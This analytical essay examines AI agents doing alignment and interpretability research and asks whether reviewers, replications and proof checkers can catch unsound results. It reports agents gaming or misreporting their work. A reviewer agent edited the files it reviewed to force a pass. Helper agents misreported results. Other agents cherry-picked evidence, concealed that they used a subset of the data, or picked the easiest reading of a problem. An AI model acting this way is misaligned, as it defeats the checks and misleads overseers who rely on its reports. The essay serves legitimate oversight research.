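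Most of the agents' methods were refinements of published ones. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. Access to earlier work seemed to help. In a comparison of only two runs on sycophancy, agents given a literature survey closed 29 per cent of the gap, while those without one closed 21 per cent.

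The best human and automated ideas for reducing deception also had the same core, training a model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. When the researchers required the agents to be more original, the resulting method did much better in the audits on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Refining known methods is useful because an alignment team needs fixes that work, even if they aren't new. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents could start a new line of research.

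### Aligning an early version of Claude

If developers use each generation of AI to align the next, agents will have to work on models stronger than themselves. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some alignment training, but not most of it. The agent could create training data but couldn't invent new training procedures. Its score was the share of the safety gap it closed in Petri audits that covered ten faults together.

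In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65 per cent of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The researchers rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested, so the agent couldn't easily use those shortcuts.

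This is an impressive result, but the comparison with the released model is hard to interpret. The agent worked only on ten faults, and the same kind of audit guided its search and measured its success. Anthropic's normal training has to cover much more, which also complicates Anthropic's claim that the agent's solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

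Still, the agent substantially improved a large commercial model on measures that people had chosen, which is more than the April method achieved with Claude Sonnet 4. If the improvement lasts, developers could use agents to produce a first version of their alignment training and then look for faults that the audit missed.

### Improving an interpretability tool

Agents have also raised scores in interpretability, at much lower cost. In the experiment behind *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, an independent researcher told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve sparse autoencoders and left it running overnight. These tools are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which features a real language model contains. The researcher therefore used an artificial model with about 16,000 known features. The score was

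F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the SAE's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of a feature's appearances that the SAE detects. The best existing design the researcher had tested scored 0.88.

Claude repeatedly thought of an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and reported the result. By morning the score had reached 0.95. After another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, it reached 0.97, which matched the score of a simple classifier that the researcher had regarded as the ceiling.

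One of Claude's ideas came from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. The method estimates which features are present, then uses what this leaves unexplained to correct that estimate. Claude adapted it for SAEs without a hint. Several of the other improvements were already options in the researcher's code or came from the researcher's suggestions.

The researcher hasn't been able to confirm the gains on real language models. On these models, the 2010 method seems to fail at its original setting, and at gentler settings its effect is hard to distinguish from noise. Testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000.

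A reader reported that a team of Claude agents had scored 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different method, which they hadn't tested on real models either. Another reader warned that some of these gains may be noise, because agents can try far more ideas than people can. The researcher agreed that this was probably happening, but thought the approach was worthwhile even if only one idea in ten was useful.

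Claude also made mistakes that a careful researcher would have caught. In one case a bug kept an experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work. It also tended to keep building on its first successes until the researcher pushed it to try something different.

Goodfire gave an early version of its agent the more open task of finding interesting SAE features in a genomics model. The agent found one that responds to ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make proteins. Goodfire's researchers and their partners had already found this feature and included it in a paper on the model. The agent picked it out without a score to guide it, which is encouraging. But this is one example that Goodfire chose to publish, and its researchers could easily judge the result because they already knew the feature.

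In other cases, Goodfire's agents emphasised the one input in a hundred that supported their conclusion. Goodfire often runs several agents on the same question, so only one has to find something useful. If they all reach the same conclusion, Goodfire treats this as a kind of replication, although agents built on the same model may share mistakes.

### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended research more systematically. The study gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work.

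One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. David Africa, whose forecast of automation appears above, was one of its reviewers. The other question was how to detect when new data differs from the data used to train a model for tabular data, which isn't an alignment problem but requires many of the same research skills.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and each had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processor time for experiments. They could also search the web, start helper agents, and send drafts to AI reviewers.

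The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed the literature well enough to impress the reviewers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who gave Kirgis et al. their predictions in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the ones the original authors had first considered, but gave up on most of them after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts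 can't support such a general conclusion.

While the agents worked, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started again with a different approach. One lenient outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

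Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped claims that would have made their papers more attractive and reported negative results instead. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent noticed each time. Agents may have less reason to cheat when they have no metric to optimize, although these agents could have tried to fool their AI reviewers.

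The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A software fault wiped the agents' working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other.

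To test whether the software had caused the poor results, the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had mostly used artificially altered data. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and again made no original contribution.

More reasoning helped Opus 4.8. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, it wrote papers that Kirgis and colleagues didn't consider worth sending to the reviewers. Newer models may also do better, and the researchers plan to test stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5.

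### From scored tasks to open questions

Anthropic's August experiment and the main test by Kirgis and colleagues both used Claude Opus 4.8. The model outdid experienced researchers' ideas on seven faults in Anthropic's experiment, but couldn't adequately answer either of two research questions in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents managed the engineering in both experiments, so a lack of technical skill doesn't explain the difference.

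A more likely explanation is that the August agents got frequent, reliable feedback. Each training run took half an hour, and then the agent knew whether its idea had worked and could try a variation. With about 150 attempts, it could succeed even if most of them failed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment had refuted a hypothesis or was just too small to test it. They often judged this badly, and they had no score to check their judgment against.

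The two experiments also had different standards. Chen and colleagues wanted methods that reduced a fault, while Kirgis and colleagues wanted an original contribution worthy of a leading conference. Many of the August methods might also have failed the second standard, because they refined published work. Agents can therefore be useful to an alignment team before they can do original research, and the difference in the agents' performance was somewhat smaller than the two results suggest.

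Even on scored tasks, agents need quick experiments. In 48 hours, an agent has time for at most 96 half-hour training runs. If a fault appeared only after the trained model had worked on a task for two days, the agent could test only one method in that time. Chen and colleagues expect slow feedback to hold back alignment research more than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments are worth running. Such a model would need something like research taste, which the agents lacked in the open-ended test.

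Methods that agents discover can carry over to similar problems, particularly if the agents have to satisfy several different tests during the search. The August methods worked on hidden benchmarks and somewhat larger models, while methods that agents developed on a single benchmark mostly failed on others. There is much less evidence that an agent's success on scored tasks predicts good judgement on open questions, and the results with Opus 4.8 suggest that it doesn't.

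Agents can do more of the research if people design good scores for it. At Timaeus and Resolution, for example, agents of this kind could search for training data that corrects a measured bias in a reward model, if people also test for side effects such as needless refusals. Deciding whether a cluster of susceptibilities matters for safety is more like the questions the agents failed on.

Anthropic hopes that training a strong model on a much weaker model's judgements, which the April experiment studied, will eventually help with such questions. If this worked, people's imperfect judgements of research proposals might be enough to train agents that judge them well. Such a method would have to work on large models, but the one Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no measurable difference. It would also have to work on fuzzy tasks, which have no agreed correct answers for calculating how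 much of the gap the stronger model has recovered.

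## Whether people can tell sound results from unsound ones

AI agents can produce research much faster than people can check it. Kirgis and colleagues used reviewers who had spent months on the same questions as the agents, but most automated research won't get reviewers like that. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from November 2025, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago said that the bottleneck was now reviewing agents' work and deciding whether to trust it, not getting them to run experiments.

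### An AI reviewer that runs the code

Tan wants to automate part of the review. He and his colleagues built an AI reviewer for this called MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Story is Not the Science*. It receives a study's plan, code and data as well as its report, and can run the code. It answers a list of yes-or-no questions about coherence, reproducibility and generalisability.

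For coherence, it checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. In one project, an agent looked for the parts of a model that do a certain grammatical task. It reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the parts it found retained minus 4.2 per cent of the model's performance.

To check reproducibility, one agent repeats the experiments without access to the report, so it can't copy the numbers, and another compares the new results with the old ones. In one case the original agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, and the repeat gave 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't mentioned it.

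To test generalisability, an agent tries to apply the findings to a different model, new data or a related task. This is the hardest part to judge because even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

Running the code matters because a report can describe experiments that never happened. Besides the missing ablation studies mentioned earlier, Tan describes agents that claimed to have tested a cause but used a check that can't reveal causes. For its "validation", one agent only checked whether a component was on a list. People's projects have similar gaps. One reported how well its method withstood attacks, but its published files contained no code for the attacks. The researchers may well have run the attacks, but nobody can repeat them from those files.

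Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 20 produced by agents and ten written by people. Half of the agents' projects replicated known results and half explored open questions. An expert reviewed each project using the same questions, taking an average of 2.2 hours. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's. It agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of judgements, but on only about 45 per cent when it couldn't run the code.

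The experts found 87 faults. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. If all 138 faults are real, the experts missed 37 per cent of them, even though they had a checklist and were looking for faults. Some of the 51 are debatable, since repeated blocks of code, for example, may not count as a fault, but the experts mostly agreed with MechEvalAgent's judgements when they rated them afterwards.

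Biologists use a simple formula to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and it gives a rough idea of how many faults both reviewers missed. If the experts and MechEvalAgent find faults independently, the total number is about

87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153

where 118 is the number MechEvalAgent found. Together they found 138, so about 15 would remain. But subtle faults are probably hard for both, in which case they missed more than 15, and the formula can't show how many more.

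Finding most of the 20 faults that only the experts found required understanding what a result meant. For example, an agent reported that a neuron had an effect of 0.13 across a set of language tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone. An AI reviewer that misses faults like this would still save experts a lot of time, but it couldn't replace them.

The study has clear limits. The three experts co-wrote the paper, each project had only one expert reviewer, and MechEvalAgent used a single company's software.

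### Who reviews the reviewer

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. Tan admits that nobody knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this one. A second AI reviewer could check its work, but that reviewer would also need to be checked.

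This regress stops if people can test a reviewer on work whose faults they already know. *SnapJudge* (2026) does this with mathematical proofs from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and later withdrawn. Human reviewers had found flaws in some proofs and described others as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how serious each proof's problems were. It rated a flawed proof as worse than a sound one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to help an editor decide what to read first, but not to approve a proof that no person has read.

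*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces another such test, which checks whether AI graders find the same errors in AI-written proofs that experts reported. The test includes only proofs on which the experts agreed, which makes the answers more reliable but leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge.

Agreement between AI reviewers can be misleading too. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an AI system that took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for school students and scored 30 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, with full marks on four of the six problems. Its own verifiers and a separate jury of AI models gave substantial credit to its proofs for the other two, but the official graders gave each of those proofs one point out of seven. Two proofs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a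 second opinion from AI can repeat the first one's mistake, even on school-level problems with known solutions.

### Giving researchers faulty work

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing human reviewers by giving AI safety researchers faulty research or a faulty model without telling them about the flaws. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, they couldn't be expected to find complicated ones easily, even in work by AI systems that aren't scheming.

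The author now thinks this plan mostly doesn't work in its original form, but that a similar one might. He or she mentions "various reasons" without explaining them. One weakness is that only a bad result would be conclusive, since researchers who catch simple flaws may still miss complicated ones. Volunteers in an experiment may also read more carefully than they would at work. The author is no longer working on the project, and suggests the field could instead assume that people are bad at finding such flaws and start looking for remedies.

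The closest attempt the author knows of is a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, in which several interpretability teams investigated a model that the researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. A contest like this can show which methods help investigators find a hidden aim. It is a weaker test of everyday review, because the teams have only one model to investigate and good reason to be suspicious, unlike someone reading an agent's hundredth report of the month. The proposal would also test whether people notice faults in research, whereas these teams were looking for a fault in a model.

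The experts in the MechEvalAgent study judged whole research projects, which is closer to everyday review. But nobody had planted the faults, so the total number is unknown. The study can show that the experts missed some faults, but not what share they found.

### What expert referees find in AI proofs

Mathematics is a better test of expert review because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a correct proof. It also matters directly to Resolution, which wants agents to prove theorems about alignment. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved themselves but not yet published.

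In February 2026, OpenAI used an internal model to attempt the first ten problems. According to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company initially thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. OpenAI still believed at least five of the other proofs were probably right.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and collected 39 solutions. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was flawless or needed only minor corrections. One proof used an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

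The referees also noticed that the AI systems tended to write out the routine steps in great detail and skip the most difficult ones. Some proofs relied on "standard arguments" for a crucial step, or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who judges a proof by how careful it looks could easily accept a bad proof written this way.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a newer system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems from the second round. But nine solutions were approved by AI verifiers, not expert referees, and the tenth was only partial. Given what happened at the Olympiad, the AI verifiers' approval is weaker evidence than the referees' approval would be.

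Experts can also sort good steps from bad ones while they work with an AI system. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove a 1983 conjecture about an optimisation method. ChatGPT repeatedly gave him wrong proofs that contained some useful steps. He kept those steps, discarded the rest and asked again. He proved a simplified version in about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later. The approach worked because he knew the field and checked everything himself, but the checking also limited how fast he could go.

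Careful review takes a lot of time. The 30 referees in the second round met for two days. If they all worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of one person's time, and no solution was longer than 12 pages. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. At the same rate, refereeing them would take one person about 1,100 working days, or more than seven weeks for 30 people who between them knew every field involved.

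### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker does part of this work with little further effort once someone has translated the statement and proof into a formal language such as Lean. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that a successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. It doesn't show that the statement means what the mathematician intended, or that the result is new or important.

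In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that Aletheia's own verifier approved 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
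| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't mean to ask | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language. If someone had translated them all into Lean, keeping Aletheia's interpretation of each problem, a perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and passed the other 63. Useful answers would have made up 21 per cent of those that passed, compared with 6.5 per cent of the original 200. The rest of those that passed, almost four in five, would still have answered the wrong question.

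These answers came from an older model, and newer ones may do better. But Feng and colleagues noticed that when a problem was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, which they compare to reward hacking. The same tendency would be more dangerous in alignment research, because researchers may not agree on what they mean by deception, whereas an expert can usually tell what Erdős meant.

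Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the result is new. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. In August 2026, OpenAI presented ten formally checked results by Astra. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems and had criticised the earlier claim, called these "big news". A mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

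The result that encouraged Resolution's founders was a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which an internal OpenAI model found in May 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reports that people substantially improved on it within weeks. This is good evidence that experts can understand and use an AI system's work. But Erdős had stated the conjecture precisely in 1946, so the model's task didn't include working out what to prove.

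Most of the October manuscripts haven't had that kind of attention. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version in Lean. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

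OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases because of problems with their statements or assumptions, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because outside experts had barely started to read the manuscripts. Encouragingly, OpenAI's own audit found the sign error quickly, but only after publication.

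Some of the manuscripts may be too unclear to review. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read one about a problem he had long found interesting. He said he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it to him. A formal proof could still show that such a result is correct, but it wouldn't help people understand the argument well enough to see whether it applies elsewhere.

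### A correct theorem about the wrong quantity

Alignment research adds another difficulty, because its theorems have to describe real neural networks. The following example is invented. Suppose a network contains a signal h that is 1 when the model thinks nobody is watching and 0 otherwise. The signal passes through two weights, u and v, and adds

u · v · h

to the model's tendency to misbehave. An agent defines the signal's influence as the size of u. It then studies a training method that multiplies u by 0.9 at every step, and proves that after t steps

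|u| = 0.9^t · (size of u at the start)

If u starts at 1, the influence falls below 0.01 after 44 steps and keeps shrinking. The theorem is correct, and a proof checker would accept it.

But the theorem doesn't cover v, which training also changes. If misbehaviour raises the model's score, v may grow while u shrinks. After 44 steps u is about 0.0097. If v has meanwhile grown from 1 to about 103, their product is still 1, and the model misbehaves exactly as much as before. Real networks often have this kind of freedom, which also lowers their LLC.

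The agent could run an experiment that switches h on and off and records how the model behaves, which would make the mistake obvious. But if the experiment measured only u during training, it would confirm the theorem, and the claim would get through both of Resolution's filters.

The agent could define the influence as |u · v| instead. It would then need to prove something about how v changes, which is harder and might require an assumption that real training doesn't satisfy. Someone would still have to check whether the model has some other way to detect that it is unobserved.

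### Which safeguards catch which failures

No single safeguard works against every kind of mistake. The table compares the main ones.

| Safeguard | What it should catch | Evidence so far | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code again | Bugs, missing experiments and selective reporting | MechEvalAgent agreed with experts far more often when it could run code | A sound experiment that measures the wrong thing |
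| Held-out tests | Methods that work only on the tests used to develop them | Anthropic's August methods also worked on hidden benchmarks, but some shortcuts in April passed harder test questions | A weakness that all the tests share |
| Review by a different model family | Mistakes typical of one family | GPT-5 caught an error in Claude's code at Goodfire | Mistakes that many models make |
| Independent replication | Chance results and hidden choices by one researcher or agent | Goodfire runs several agents on the same question | Errors that come from a shared model or method |
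| A proof checker | Invalid steps | Very reliable for formal proofs | A wrong definition or an unrealistic assumption |
| Expert referees | Misread questions and gaps in difficult steps | First Proof's referees found many such gaps | Faults that the experts don't think to look for |

How much a replication shows depends on how independent it is. Running the same code twice will usually reproduce its bugs. An agent that writes new code from the description can catch those bugs, but may copy a bad definition. A different team that starts from the original question might choose a better definition, but this takes almost as much work as the first study.

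The evidence for checking research with models from different families is weaker than the popularity of the practice suggests. Nobody has measured how often models from different companies miss the same faults in alignment research, although researchers could do so by planting faults in finished studies.

Held-out tests are most useful when nobody can use them to guide the search. Each time an agent sees its score on a held-out test, it can adapt its method to that test, so the test gradually becomes an ordinary one. Developers therefore need a supply of new tests, and tests for a hidden aim are hard to make.

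Expert referees are the only safeguard in the table meant to catch a badly chosen question or definition. If agents and proof checkers remove the bugs and invalid steps first, the referees can spend their time on the definitions and assumptions.

### The evidence for two filters

The hope behind Resolution is that proofs and experiments together will screen out false progress. The evidence supports part of this. Formal proofs and repeated experiments both catch errors that readers miss, and they catch different ones. AI systems can now write hundreds of proofs, so agents could use proofs to check many claims.

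Theory can also help researchers find a problem with a result that looks successful. In Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets, more models learned to check the nesting, but the LLC of the counting solution didn't change in the predicted way. Someone who saw only the score would have had reason to think the researchers' explanation was right.

The most important evidence is missing, because none of these studies tested the same set of alignment claims with both experiments and proofs and counted how many false ones passed. So nobody knows whether proofs would remove most of the false claims that pass the experiments or only a few. Aletheia's results give some reason for concern, because most of the answers that a perfect checker would have passed addressed the wrong question. An experiment designed around the same misreading would probably have passed them too.

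A proof checker also can't verify the informal proofs that Resolution plans to start with. Resolution would depend on AI reviewers and scarce experts to check them, and First Proof's referees found that AI-written proofs tend to be weakest at the most difficult steps.
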